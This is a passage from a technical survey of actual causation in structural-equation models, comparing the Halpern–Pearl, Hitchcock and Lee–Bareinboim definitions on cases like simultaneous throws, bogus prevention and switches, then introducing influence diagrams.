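   - (b) if we set X to x and the off-path variables to the chosen values, Y is still y, even if we also reset any of the process variables to their actual values.
3. X = x is minimal. A candidate cause may be a conjunction of several events, and this condition removes any that are not needed, such as an arsonist's sneeze.

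Condition 2(a) is the but-for test under altered circumstances, and 2(b) limits which circumstances we may consider. Without 2(b), Billy's throw would count as a cause in the late-preemption case, because the shattering depends on it if Suzy does not throw. Condition 2(b) excludes this circumstance because the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock misses, as it actually did.

In his survey, Hitchcock tests Suzy's throw in the simultaneous case by taking A and W as the process variables and B as the only off-path variable. The test sets B to 0 and uses 0 as the alternative value for A.

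| Condition | What we set | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | A = 1, W = 1 | yes |
| 2(a) | A = 0, B = 0 | W = 0 | yes |
| 2(b), no reset | A = 1, B = 0 | W = 1 | yes |
| 2(b), resetting W | A = 1, B = 0, W = 1 | W = 1 | yes |
| 3 | nothing | A = 1 is a single event | yes |

So Suzy's throw is a cause of the breaking, and by symmetry so is Billy's.

The votes also qualify as causes. If we set V₂ to 0 and leave V₁ at 1, M falls to 1 but the measure still passes, and it also passes if we reset M to 2. If we set both votes to 0 without resetting M, the measure fails. The count M may change because 2(b) requires only the outcome to stay the same.

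### The unloaded threat and the 2005 revision

The freedom to choose values for off-path variables soon produced a false cause. In an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if one man loads a second man's gun and the second man shoots, or if a third man loads and shoots his own gun. The first man loads the gun, but the second does not shoot. The third man does, and the prisoner dies. Let L stand for the loading, F for the second man's shooting, C for the third man's loading and shooting, and D for the death:

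- L = 1, F = 0, C = 1
- D = (L ∧ F) ∨ C

Loading the gun did not kill the prisoner, because nobody fired it. The 2001 definition still counts the loading as a cause, because it lets us treat F and C as off-path variables and set F to 1 and C to 0. With those values, the prisoner dies if the gun is loaded and lives if it is not. For the same reason, the loading is also on a weakly active route.

The 2005 version of *Causes and Explanations* strengthens 2(b). The outcome must persist when we set *any subset* of the off-path variables to their chosen values and leave the others to their equations. If we set C to 0 and leave F alone, F is 0, and the prisoner lives even though the gun is loaded. This choice of off-path variables therefore fails, and so does every other choice. The two throws and the two votes still pass.

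Hitchcock thinks the revision was unnecessary. In his view this is a case of preemption, and the 2001 definition can handle it if we add one more variable. For example, we can add H = L ∧ F, which represents whether a bullet leaves the second man's gun, so that D = H ∨ C. If we again set F to 1 and C to 0, condition 2(b) requires the prisoner to die even when we reset H to its actual value, 0. But he lives, so the condition fails. We already needed variables for the hits to distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's in late preemption, so this repair is not specific to one example.

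The revision also allowed some causes to consist of several events together. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that under the 2001 definition every cause in a finite model is a single event. The 2005 paper repeated this result for the new definition, but Halpern showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that it does not hold there.

Both versions also give odd verdicts about elections. Suppose one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. Only the winner's 17 supporters are causes of the victory. But if a third candidate was on the ballot and got no votes, the 2 people who voted for the loser become causes too. This is because if 8 of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, the count would have been 9 to 2 to 8, and if one of the loser's 2 supporters had then also switched to the third candidate, the result would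 have been a tie. Halpern credits this example to the philosopher Jonathan Livengood.

Counting every supporter as a cause can seem too coarse, even without a third candidate. Hana Chockler and Halpern therefore defined a *degree of responsibility*, equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on the cause. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, compare two elections. In a 6–5 vote, the result depends on each of the winner's supporters, so each has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other people must switch first, so each has responsibility 1/6. In the window example, one change is enough, so each throw has responsibility 1/2.

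### Halpern's 2015 definition

Halpern returned in 2015 to the idea behind the active-route test. When we explain why Suzy rather than Billy broke the bottle, he observed, we point to what actually happened, namely that her rock hit it and his did not. His modified definition keeps conditions 1 and 3 but replaces condition 2 with a simpler one:

- There is a set of variables (possibly empty) such that, if we freeze them at their actual values and set X to some alternative value x′, Y is no longer y.

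Condition 2(b) becomes unnecessary. Freezing variables at their actual values while X keeps its own actual value changes nothing, so the outcome persists automatically.

This removes the false causes in the last two examples. We cannot suppose that the second man shot, or that eight voters defected to a third candidate, because neither happened. It also removes a false cause in a puzzle by the philosopher Brad Weslake. A lamp has three switches, each with the positions −1, 0 and 1, and it is on if at least two of them are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. The first switch seems irrelevant, because it matches neither of the others. But the 2001 and 2005 definitions count its position as a cause, because if the second switch were at 1, the lamp would depend on the first. Halpern's definition does not count it, because we cannot move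 the second switch from its actual position.

Under this definition, neither throw by itself is a cause of the window breaking. The only variable we could freeze to try to make W depend on A is B, and freezing B at its actual value of 1 keeps W at 1. But the definition also applies to conjunctions. Setting both A and B to 0 makes W 0, and neither change is enough alone, so the pair "A = 1 and B = 1" is minimal. The two throws together are therefore a cause, and each is *part of a cause*. Similarly, in the 17–2 election, any eight of the winner's supporters together are a cause, since if they had switched to the opponent the count would have been 9–10.

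Halpern thinks that what we call causes in ordinary speech are often parts of causes on his definition. He also proves that any part of a cause on his definition is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, but the converse fails, as the lamp example shows. He sees arguments for and against treating the two throws as a joint cause. The older definitions call each throw a cause outright, which may be a virtue, but his definition separates this case from one where the window is so thick that only two rocks together can break it. In that case W = A ∧ B, and each throw is a cause by itself because the breaking depends on it. The older definitions give the same answer in both cases.

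The definitions also differ in another of Halpern's examples, where the contributions are unequal. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, Company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Whether each company counts as a cause under a given definition depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

| Kilograms needed | Active-route test | 2001 and 2005 definitions | 2015 definition |
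|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 80 | A | A, and B if A could have dumped, say, 50 | A |
| 50 | neither | A and B | A and B jointly |

In the middle row, whether the older definitions count Company B as a cause depends on what other amounts Company A could have dumped. Halpern is unsure of the right answer. He notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause, and suggests that degrees of responsibility and blame may suit the question better.

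### Adding the mechanism

Halpern's joint verdict can change if we add variables for how the outcome came about. Let E₁ be 1 if only Suzy's rock breaks the window, E₂ be 1 if only Billy's does, and E₃ be 1 if both do:

- E₁ = A ∧ ¬B
- E₂ = ¬A ∧ B
- E₃ = A ∧ B
- W = E₁ ∨ E₂ ∨ E₃

In the actual situation, E₁ and E₂ are 0 and E₃ is 1. If we freeze E₁ and E₂ at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, E₃ becomes 0 and the window does not break. Her throw is now a cause by itself under the 2015 definition, and so is Billy's. The active-route test gives the same result, since A → E₃ → W is an active route in this model.

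Halpern, who gives the example with lightning and a match, considers this a merit, because if we include these variables, we care about the mechanism, and the mechanism would have been different without Suzy's throw. Hitchcock's conditions for an appropriate model make it hard to defend the active-route test in the same way. They rule out treating two aspects of one event as cause and effect, and the window's breaking under two rocks does not seem to be a separate event from its breaking.

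If we add only one of the new variables, E₂, the last equation becomes W = A ∨ E₂. Freezing E₂ at 0 and removing Suzy's throw then keeps the window from breaking, but no choice of variables to freeze makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw. Suzy's throw is therefore the only cause, and Billy's is not even part of one. Halpern defends this result too, arguing that someone who uses such a model is interested only in whether the window broke because of Suzy. But the children play the same role in the story, and the difference between them comes entirely from the modeler's choice of variables.

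### Active routes compared with the later definitions

An active route from X to Y is enough for X to cause Y under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions. If we freeze the intermediate variables that are not on the route at their actual values, Y depends on X, as 2(a) and Halpern's replacement for it require. Condition 2(b) holds automatically because the frozen values are the actual ones.

The reverse does not hold, for two reasons. The 2001 and 2005 definitions count each of the simultaneous throws as a cause because they allow off-path variables to take values they did not actually have. The 2015 definition does not allow this, but it lets us freeze *any* set of variables, so it can leave several routes open at once, whereas the active-route test requires us to freeze every intermediate variable off a single route.

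Halpern gives a model in which this matters. One can read it as a story in which an officer orders two soldiers to fire, both obey, and either shot would be fatal:

- O = 1
- R₁ = O and R₂ = O
- D = R₁ ∨ R₂

Without the order, neither soldier would have fired and the victim would have lived, so the order is a but-for cause of the death. But no route from the order to the death is active. To test the route through the first soldier, we hold fixed that the second fired, so the victim dies with or without the order. The same is true of the route through the second soldier. The active-route test therefore fails to identify a but-for cause, even though it was meant to find causes that the but-for test misses.

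Hitchcock has two possible replies. First, his definition requires an active route in *an* appropriate model, and if we leave out the soldiers, D = O and the direct route is active. This preserves the verdict, but it means we can't trust a negative result until we have also considered simpler models. Second, he allowed in a footnote that people sometimes judge causation by the net effect along all routes. Weakly active routes would also solve the problem, since the second soldier's holding fire is in the redundancy range, but Halpern objects that they give up the restriction to actual values.

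The following table shows whether each definition counts the event as a cause in the models without extra variables.

| Event | Active route | Weakly active route | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two simultaneous throws | no | yes | yes | yes | part of a cause |
| One of two votes, counted by machine | no | no | yes | yes | part of a cause |
| The order to two soldiers | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
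| Loading the gun that nobody fired | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| The lamp's mismatched switch | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The active-route test produces no false causes in these examples, but it misses the true causes in the first three rows. Using weakly active routes identifies two of those but also includes both false causes. The 2015 definition gives the most plausible answers, if one accepts "part of a cause" as the answer for the throws and the votes.

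### How hard causes are to compute

One can check these definitions by hand in models with a handful of variables, but the search can become infeasible in large models. Computer scientists have classified how hard the problem is in the worst case, using classes based on the kind of proof that a "yes" answer has. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is in the larger class *Σ₂ᵖ* if checking the proof may itself require showing that something holds in every case, out of a huge number of cases. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

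| Definition | Is this single event a cause? | Is this event or conjunction a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, two-valued variables | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| 2001, any variables | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᵖ-complete |

Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved the results for the 2001 definition, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues those for 2005, and Halpern those for 2015. The two columns agree for 2001 because causes under that definition are always single events. The classes D₁ᵖ and D₂ᵖ cover problems that combine a "yes" question with a "no" question, at the level of NP and of Σ₂ᵖ respectively. Checking a joint cause involves both questions because the cause must pass condition 2 and every smaller part of it must fail. The 2005 revision made the problem harder even for two-valued variables, since one has to check every subset of the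 off-path variables. Halpern's 2015 definition drops that check, which lowers the difficulty by one level.

Choosing which variables to freeze is still hard. Halpern proves this by a reduction from Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values to the variables X₁, …, Xₙ makes a formula φ true. He builds a model in which X₀ is 0, every other Xᵢ copies X₀, and Y = X₀ ∧ φ. To show that X₀ = 0 caused Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1, which also sets every other Xᵢ to 1 except those we freeze at 0. Y then becomes 1 exactly when the resulting values make φ true. Finding the right variables to freeze is therefore the same as finding an assignment that satisfies φ, and there are 2ⁿ possible choices.

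The active-route test is quick in this model because each route determines which variables to freeze, and there are at most n + 1 routes. In general, testing one route requires solving the equations only once for each alternative value of the cause, but the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

Faster methods are still possible for models with a favorable structure, despite the worst-case results. In *Productive Actual Causation*, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) propose a new definition and an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of variables if the number of parents per variable and the length of the routes are bounded. They tested the algorithm on random models with up to 20 variables. Their definition allows non-actual values only for variables that would stay the same if the cause changed. Billy's simultaneous throw is such a variable, so each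 child's throw is a cause without appeal to joint causes. But in Hitchcock's four-variable model of "Backup", both the bullet and Supervisor's shot would change if Trainee did not fire. That leaves nothing to hold fixed, so on this definition Trainee's shot is not a cause of Victim's death.

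## Cases with the same equations and different verdicts

Every definition so far uses only the equations and the actual values of the variables, so it must give the same verdicts on any two stories that share both. But people judge the two stories differently in some such pairs.

### An antidote to no poison

The best-known pair is the two simultaneous throws and *bogus prevention*, a case that the philosopher Eric Hiddleston published in 2005. An assassin plans to poison King's coffee but changes her mind. King's bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee, as he does every morning. King drinks it and survives. Let R be 1 if the assassin refrains, G be 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote, and L be 1 if King lives. King dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so L = R ∨ G.

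| | Two throws | Bogus prevention |
|---|---|---|
| First event | A = 1, Suzy throws | R = 1, the assassin refrains |
| Second event | B = 1, Billy throws | G = 1, the bodyguard gives the antidote |
| Outcome | W = A ∨ B, the window breaks | L = R ∨ G, King lives |
| Without the second event | W = 1 | L = 1 |
| Without either event | W = 0 | L = 0 |
| Usual judgment of the second event | a cause | not a cause |

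The antidote has the same place in its model as Billy's throw has in the model of his case. Both are therefore causes under the weakly-active-route test and the 2001 and 2005 Halpern–Pearl definitions, and parts of causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. The original active-route test also treats the two alike but counts neither as a cause, which is correct for the antidote and wrong for the throw.

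The original test has trouble with a different pair. *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock 2007) presents it as a counterexample to Hitchcock's own theory. An assistant bodyguard who wants a promotion puts an antidote in the coffee. His friend then adds poison to make it look as if the assistant has foiled an assassination. The friend would not have added the poison without the antidote. If G is 1 when the assistant gives the antidote and R is 1 when the friend refrains, the equations are G = 1, R = ¬G and L = G ∨ R. These are the equations of "Backup" without the bullet. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the drinker dies, so under the test the antidote is a cause of his survival.

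Many people reject that verdict, because the antidote countered only a danger it had itself brought about. But Hitchcock reports that some accept it and many have no clear opinion, so this pair is weaker evidence than bogus prevention.

Ned Hall, whose 2007 paper drew attention to these pairs, concluded that the equations cannot distinguish protection against a real threat from a mere precaution. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, illustrates the difference with a neighborhood patrol. The patrol causes a family to sleep undisturbed if it stops a burglar, but not if no burglar comes, even though it would have stopped one.

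McDonald points out that we must either deny that the two stories differ in what caused what, or say that the shared model is unsuitable for at least one of them. Lee and Bareinboim in effect deny the difference. Their definition counts the antidote as a cause, and they attribute our reluctance to call it one to the fact that not being poisoned is normal. Most philosophers who have written on the problem say instead that the model is unsuitable for at least one of the stories.

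### Default and deviant values

Hitchcock himself proposed a solution in 2007, which was to add information about which values are normal. A variable's *default* value is the one we would expect if nothing intervened, and its other values are *deviant*. By default, living people stay alive and dead people stay dead, so in a model of Jesus raising Lazarus, the default is that Lazarus is dead. For human actions, the default is usually not to act.

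This separates the two stories, because the window's breaking is deviant and King's staying alive is a default. Hitchcock holds that a deviant value needs another deviant value to explain it, and builds this into a rule about networks. The *network* from X to Y consists of X, Y and every variable on a route between them. It is *self-contained* if each variable in it takes a default value whenever all its parents in the network take default values and any parents outside the network keep their actual values. In a self-contained network, X = x is a cause of Y = y exactly when Y depends on X in the but-for sense.

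To apply the rule to King, we can rewrite the model so that 0 is always the default. P is 1 if there is poison, G is 1 if there is an antidote, and D is 1 if King dies, so D = P ∧ ¬G.

1. The network from G to D contains only those two variables.
2. If we set G to 0 and leave P at its actual value of 0, D is 0, which is its default. The network is self-contained.
3. D does not depend on G, so the antidote did not cause King's survival.

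Step 2 has a different result for Billy's throw. If we set B to 0 and leave Suzy's throw in place, the window still breaks, which is deviant, so the network is not self-contained and the rule gives no verdict. Hitchcock then falls back on his earlier theory or on Halpern and Pearl's, both of which count Billy's throw as a cause.

| Candidate cause and outcome | Self-contained? | But-for dependence? | Result |
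|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote without poison, survival | yes | no | not a cause |
| Antidote that prompts the poisoning, survival | yes | no | not a cause |
| One of two throws, breaking | no | no | left to another test |
| Trainee's shot, death | no | no | left to another test |
| Withholding an antidote from a poisoned man, death | no | yes | "parasitic" dependence |
| One of two antidotes to real poison, survival | yes | no | not a cause |

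In the fifth row, the death depends on the bodyguard's inaction only because someone else has poisoned the coffee. Hitchcock calls this kind of dependence parasitic and takes no position on whether it is causation, because philosophers disagree about omissions. The rule also gives the intuitive verdict on "Boulder", whether or not the model includes the boulder's approach.

The last row is a problem because neither bodyguard counts as a cause of the victim's survival, even though each adds enough antidote to neutralize the poison in the coffee. An anonymous referee raised this case. Hitchcock replied that we are less inclined to see causation here than in the case of two poisoners, and that only the first antidote to reach the coffee neutralizes the poison. He says that if we add variables for the state of the coffee after each dose, the rule counts the first bodyguard as a cause. But this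 does not help if both doses go in at once.

Halpern and Hitchcock later proposed ranking whole situations by how normal they are. To show that an outcome depended on an event, we may consider only situations at least as normal as what happened. We may therefore consider neither child throwing a rock, which is at least as normal as both throwing. But someone poisoning King is less normal than what happened, so we may not use that situation to show that his survival depended on the antidote. Hall and the philosopher Peter Menzies also used defaults to solve the problem.

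McDonald raises several objections to all these theories. "Normal" can refer to moral duties, social conventions, typical cases or statistical frequency, as Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledged, and a complete theory would have to specify which of these count and how to weigh them when they conflict. Even for a single variable, it can be unclear which value is the default. Hitchcock notes that a physiologist, who knows how much work the body does to stay alive, might treat death as the default. And if conventions count, such as a rule about who may take pens from a department office, then what caused what is partly up to us.

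Hitchcock accepts this consequence because he thinks we need claims of actual causation mainly to assign responsibility after the fact, so it does no harm if they reflect our norms. His view is easier to accept when we are asking who is to blame than when we are asking which of two infections killed a patient.

### What a model has to include

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2017 that the fault lies in the model of bogus prevention. On their view, as McDonald describes it, a model must include "enough events to capture the essential structure" of a situation, and this one leaves out whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. Let N be 1 if it does:

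- R = 1
- G = 1
- N = ¬R ∧ G
- L = R ∨ N

There is no poison to neutralize, so N is 0 and L is 1. The only route from the antidote to King's survival is G → N → L. L would depend on G only if we set R to 0, meaning that the assassin did poison the coffee. But that would change N to 1, and a route is weakly active only if such a setting leaves the values along it unchanged, so the antidote is not a cause. Under Halpern's 2015 definition it is not even part of a cause, because if we freeze N at 0, King's survival depends only on whether the assassin poisons the coffee.

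These are the equations for Suzy and Billy's late preemption, with the variable for Suzy's hit left out. The assassin's restraint corresponds to Suzy's throw, the antidote to Billy's throw, and the neutralization to Billy's hit. So bogus prevention now has the same equations as a case on which people give matching verdicts.

This reply is weak because, unless we know which structure is "essential", we can add variables until the verdict seems right. McDonald proposes a more precise rule, *Evident Mediation*. Suppose we add a variable between X and Z, so that X appears in the new variable's equation and the new variable appears in Z's. The new variable *fully mediates* between them if X drops out of Z's equation, and *partially mediates* if X remains. In "Backup", the bullet fully mediates between Trainee's shot and the death, because V = T ∨ S becomes V = B ∨ S. The neutralization only partially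 mediates between the assassin's restraint and King's survival, because R still appears in the equation for L.

Evident Mediation allows a model to omit variables that fully mediate, but requires it to include every variable that would partially mediate if added, provided that the model would still be accurate with it. This is because we cannot hold one of two routes fixed if they share a single arrow. The rule explains why late preemption needs a variable for Billy's hit and why "Backup" needs Supervisor.

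It also excludes the lopsided model of the simultaneous throws, which has a variable for Billy's rock breaking the window by itself but none for Suzy's rock doing so. The missing variable would also be a partial mediator, so we need both variables, or neither if these events are not really distinct from the window's breaking.

McDonald argues that a finite model can satisfy this rule, even though countless things could block a cue ball from sinking the eight ball. If there is no obstacle nearby, whether something blocks the ball does not depend on whether the player strikes it. A variable for blocking would then not mediate between the strike and the result, and we need it only if the model already includes a possible obstacle.

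It is harder to know whether we have overlooked a variable. McDonald suggests checking partly by whether the model agrees with our intuitions about what caused what. This does not make the rule depend on intuitions, since a model can satisfy the rule without our knowing that it does. But McDonald concedes that it may make the theory less able to correct our intuitions, since anyone who dislikes a verdict can claim that a variable is missing. They would then have to identify the missing variable, however.

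Evident Mediation does not change the verdict on the assistant who wants a promotion. If we add a variable for neutralization to that model, the antidote still counts as a cause of survival, because the drinker dies if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote. McDonald is willing to accept this. The model assumes that the antidote was strong enough to counter whatever poison the friend used, and it does not sound so wrong to say that a dose that strong caused the drinker to survive. We may be reluctant to say so because we don't want to give the assistant credit. McDonald grants that theories with defaults have an advantage for anyone who finds the verdict unacceptable.

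Omitting a fully mediating variable can also change the verdict. In "Boulder", the variable for the boulder's approach fully mediates between its fall and the hiker's survival, and adding it reverses the active-route verdict. Dmitri Gallow's 2021 theory is meant to rule out such reversals. It is *model-invariant*, meaning that removing an inessential variable never changes its verdict, and fully mediating variables are the main kind he considers inessential. But Gallow also relies on defaults, since on his view a cause passes deviant behavior on to its effect. His theory therefore faces McDonald's objections to norms.

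Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, a verdict can also switch between "cause" and "not a cause" without end as a modeler keeps adding variables, even if the additions leave every conditional about the original variables unchanged. Lee and Bareinboim cite a 2016 proof of this by Halpern.

### Switches

In a *switching* case, an event determines how an outcome comes about but not whether it does. Suppose a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and either circuit lights the same lamp. Let X be 1 if the switch is in the first position, C₁ and C₂ be 1 if the corresponding circuits carry current, and Y be 1 if the lamp is on:

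- X = 1
- C₁ = X
- C₂ = ¬X
- Y = C₁ ∨ C₂

This case has the same equations as "Backup" with the bullet, so the active-route test and Halpern's 2015 definition both count the switch's position as a cause of the light, even though the switch seems only to have rerouted the current.

Lee and Bareinboim designed *productive actual causation* to reject switches but keep Suzy's throw as a cause in late preemption. Their definition combines the idea that an effect depends on its cause with the idea that a cause produces its effect through a chain of intermediate events. To test whether X = x caused Y = y, we look for an alternative value x′ and a set of *witness* variables, which we may set to any values. Only variables that would keep their actual values if X were x′ can be witnesses. There are three conditions:

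1. *Dependence.* If we set X to x′ and the witnesses to the chosen values, Y is no longer y. No smaller group of these changes would be enough to change Y.
2. *Production.* There is a route from X to Y such that every intermediate variable on it changes under these settings and is itself a cause of Y = y by the same definition. None of them is a witness.
3. *Asymmetry.* If X had been x′ from the start, x′ would not have met the first two conditions as a cause of Y = y.

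Moving the switch changes both circuits, so neither can be a witness. With nothing held fixed, the lamp stays on when the switch moves, so the first condition fails.

Suzy's throw passes the test. Billy's throw would have been the same without hers, so it can be a witness, and if neither child throws, the bottle survives. The only intermediate variable on the main route is her rock's hit, which changes and is itself a cause of the shattering. The third condition holds because, if Suzy had not thrown, her not throwing would not have caused the shattering. Billy's throw fails the second condition. To make the shattering depend on his throw, we have to suppose that Suzy's rock missed. If we then remove his throw, his rock does not hit the bottle, but it did not hit the bottle in the actual case either, so nothing between his throw and the shattering has changed.

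The third condition matters when a switch selects between two independent power supplies that are both on. If we suppose that the unused supply is off, whether the lamp lights depends on the position of the switch, so the first two conditions hold. They would also have held for the other position, by the same reasoning with the roles of the supplies reversed, so under the third condition neither position counts as a cause of the lamp being lit.

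Any definition that uses only equations and values must give the same verdict on Trainee's shot as on the switch, so this one also denies that the shot is a cause. Lee and Bareinboim attribute the problem to the model and conclude that distinguishing preemption from switching is a modeling question. In late preemption, adding variables for the hits is enough to show the difference. When the backup withdraws early, as Supervisor does, they suggest two other changes to the model.

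One fix is to define the outcome so that it includes how it came about. If V can be "killed by Trainee", "killed by Supervisor" or "alive", then its actual value depends on Trainee's shot in the ordinary but-for sense. This resembles the fix that Lewis rejected, which made a victim's dinner a cause of his death. Lee and Bareinboim reply that the question determines how much detail the outcome needs, since someone who asks why a bottle shattered wants to know why it shattered rather than stayed whole. By that standard, though, asking whether Trainee caused Victim's death contrasts death with survival, so the more detailed outcome answers a different question.

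Their other suggestion comes from the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which a voluntary act by someone else breaks a causal chain. We mark Supervisor's decision as an independent agent's choice, remove the arrow into it, and fix it at its actual value. The death then depends on Trainee's shot. This step is the same as in the active-route test, but it applies only to people's choices. If Trainee's backup were an automatic gun that fires whenever he does not, his shot would again count as a switch in the model, although it seems just as clear that he killed Victim.

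The claim about modeling is more convincing when the facts determine what the outcome records. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, two clients, Alice and Bob, write to the same file on a server, with Alice first. If the server keeps the first version, only Alice is a cause of the file's final contents. If later versions overwrite earlier ones, only Bob is a cause. If the server merges the versions, both are. If the outcome records only whether the file is empty, all three policies are cases of overdetermination.

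### Causes that only raise a probability

All these models are deterministic once we fix the setting. Hitchcock deliberately left chance aside in 2007, noting that it helps with some problems and creates others. In 2017 Luke Fenton-Glynn extended Halpern and Pearl's approach to models in which a variable's parents determine only its probabilities. His basic change was to ask whether the cause made the outcome more probable, with suitable variables held fixed.

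Suppose Trainee's shot would kill with probability 0.5 and Supervisor's with probability 0.9. Trainee fires and Victim dies. His shot lowered the probability of death from 0.9 to 0.5, because it kept Supervisor from firing. But if we hold her inaction fixed, his shot raised the probability from 0 to 0.5, which supports the verdict that he killed Victim.

An event can raise the probability of an outcome without causing it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, each with an independent 0.5 chance of hitting it, and only Suzy's rock hits. Billy's throw raised the probability of shattering from 0.5 to 0.75, but it did not break the bottle. Fenton-Glynn therefore requires that a cause still raise the probability when we set any of the variables along its path to their actual values. If we set Billy's hit to its actual value, 0, the probability of shattering is 0.5 with or without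 his throw, so his throw is not a cause.

This extension does not distinguish cases that have the same equations. If every probability is 0 or 1, raising the probability of an outcome means making it happen when it otherwise would not, so the extension again treats King's unnecessary antidote the same as Billy's simultaneous throw.

### Testing definitions by example

Clark Glymour, David Danks and colleagues objected more generally to choosing between definitions in this way at all. They argued in a 2010 paper, *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay*, that the literature generalizes from intuitions about a minute fraction of the possible cases. A two-valued outcome can have 16 different equations if it has two two-valued parents, and more than four billion if it has five. A definition that gives the right answer in twenty short stories may therefore fail in most larger models, for which hardly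 anyone has intuitions.

Glymour, Danks and colleagues also doubted that philosophers' verdicts have any special authority over how people ought to judge causes. If the aim is instead to describe how people actually judge causes, the evidence should come from experiments, but the researchers found few relevant ones.

Hitchcock similarly suspects that several considerations influence our judgments and that no single coherent concept lies behind them. He suggests that the active-route test and the rule about self-contained networks each capture one consideration, so people will disagree or hesitate where the two conflict. This fits the case of the assistant's antidote, and experimenters can at least test it. But accepting it means giving up the hope that a definition could settle the hard cases.

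None of this affects what the equations imply about interventions. Hitchcock thinks norms can influence claims of actual causation, but he considers what he calls *token causal structure*, the pattern of dependence among particular events that a model represents, to be objective. People who disagree about King's antidote still agree that he would have lived without it, that he would have died without it if someone had poisoned the coffee, and that he would have lived with both the poison and the antidote. These conditionals are all they need to predict whether King will survive or to decide how to protect him.

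## From structural equations to causal influence diagrams

To choose how to protect King, a bodyguard needs to know not only what would happen if he took each action, but also which actions are available, what he will be able to observe before choosing, and how much he values each outcome. Decision analysts, who advise people on choices under uncertainty, use a type of graph that represents all of this. AI safety researchers later combined these graphs with structural equations and made an AI system the decision maker.

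### Influence diagrams

*Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention of the *influence diagram* to the mid-1970s. Analysts had previously drawn decision trees, which need a separate branch for every option and outcome, whereas an influence diagram needs only one node for each variable. It has decision nodes for choices, chance nodes for uncertain quantities, and often a utility node for how much the decision maker values the result. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a reprint of a paper from the early 1980s, presents the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can read.

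An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the decision maker will know the variable's value when choosing. Arrows into chance nodes concern probability, and a missing arrow means that the chance node is independent of the other variable, given the chance node's parents in the diagram. Neither kind of arrow has to represent causation.

David Heckerman and Ross Shachter showed that an influence diagram can omit an arrow between two variables even when changing one would change the other. Suppose you bet on a fair coin, and the person who tosses it does not know your bet. Your chance of winning is 1/2 whether you bet on heads or tails, so a diagram with nodes only for the bet and the win needs no arrow between them. Yet on any particular toss, changing your bet would change whether you won.

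An influence diagram can also have an arrow where there is no direct effect. Suppose a doctor's recommendation of a drug affects recovery only through whether the patient takes it, and a gene influences how patients respond to both the advice and the drug. If the diagram omits the gene, it needs an arrow straight from the recommendation to recovery. Patients who take the drug against advice may differ genetically from those who take it on advice, so the recommendation still helps predict recovery once we know whether the patient took the drug.

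### Causes relative to decisions

In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter define causation in terms of decisions. A set of variables C causes x, relative to the available decisions, if it meets three conditions:

1. The decisions can make a difference to x.
2. If two choices would lead to the same values for C, they would also lead to the same value for x.
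3. The second condition fails if we leave out any part of C.

Relative to the doctor's recommendation, taking the drug is therefore a cause of recovery. A different set of available decisions can yield different causes.

They preferred this to starting from Pearl's interventions because we need causal knowledge to recognize an intervention. Suppose we want to know whether considering oneself wealthy makes a person happy, and we give someone a large amount of money she knows is stolen. If she does not care where money comes from, we have intervened only on her wealth. If she does care, we have also affected her happiness directly. We cannot tell which we have done unless we already know something about what makes her happy.

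The term "causal influence diagram" comes from Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994). There it means an influence diagram in which no decision can change a variable without changing at least one of that variable's parents, which can include decisions. The coin diagram meets this condition once we add an arrow from the bet to the win.

Their 1995 paper goes further with *canonical form*, in which every variable that a decision can affect is a deterministic function of its parents. The uncertainty moves into separate variables that no decision can affect. For smoking and lung cancer, such a variable has four values, one for each type of person:

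- gets cancer only if she smokes
- gets cancer only if she does not smoke
- gets cancer either way
- does not get cancer either way

A person's type and her decision together determine whether she gets cancer. These types play the same role as the background variables in a structural-equation model. Heckerman and Shachter showed that one can translate any structural-equation model into an influence diagram in canonical form, and vice versa.

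### Dawid's objection to the equations

The statistician Philip Dawid described a similar hybrid, called a "functional influence diagram", in 2002 but argued against relying on it. His alternative keeps the probabilities and adds a node for each possible intervention to show whether someone sets a variable or leaves it alone. According to *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011), an ordinary causal graph represents the same assumptions as a diagram with one such node for every variable. Dawid (2014) considers this approach philosophically and mathematically simpler than approaches that add deterministic functions.

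He objects that the functions can go beyond any evidence we have. Compare the coin with a machine that accepts bets on heads or tails, ignores them, and pays out at random half the time. Either bet has a 1/2 chance of winning in both cases, so we couldn't tell them apart from any number of trials that record only bets and wins. But the equations differ. Someone who bet on heads and won would have lost by betting on tails if a coin decided the result, but would still have won if the machine did.

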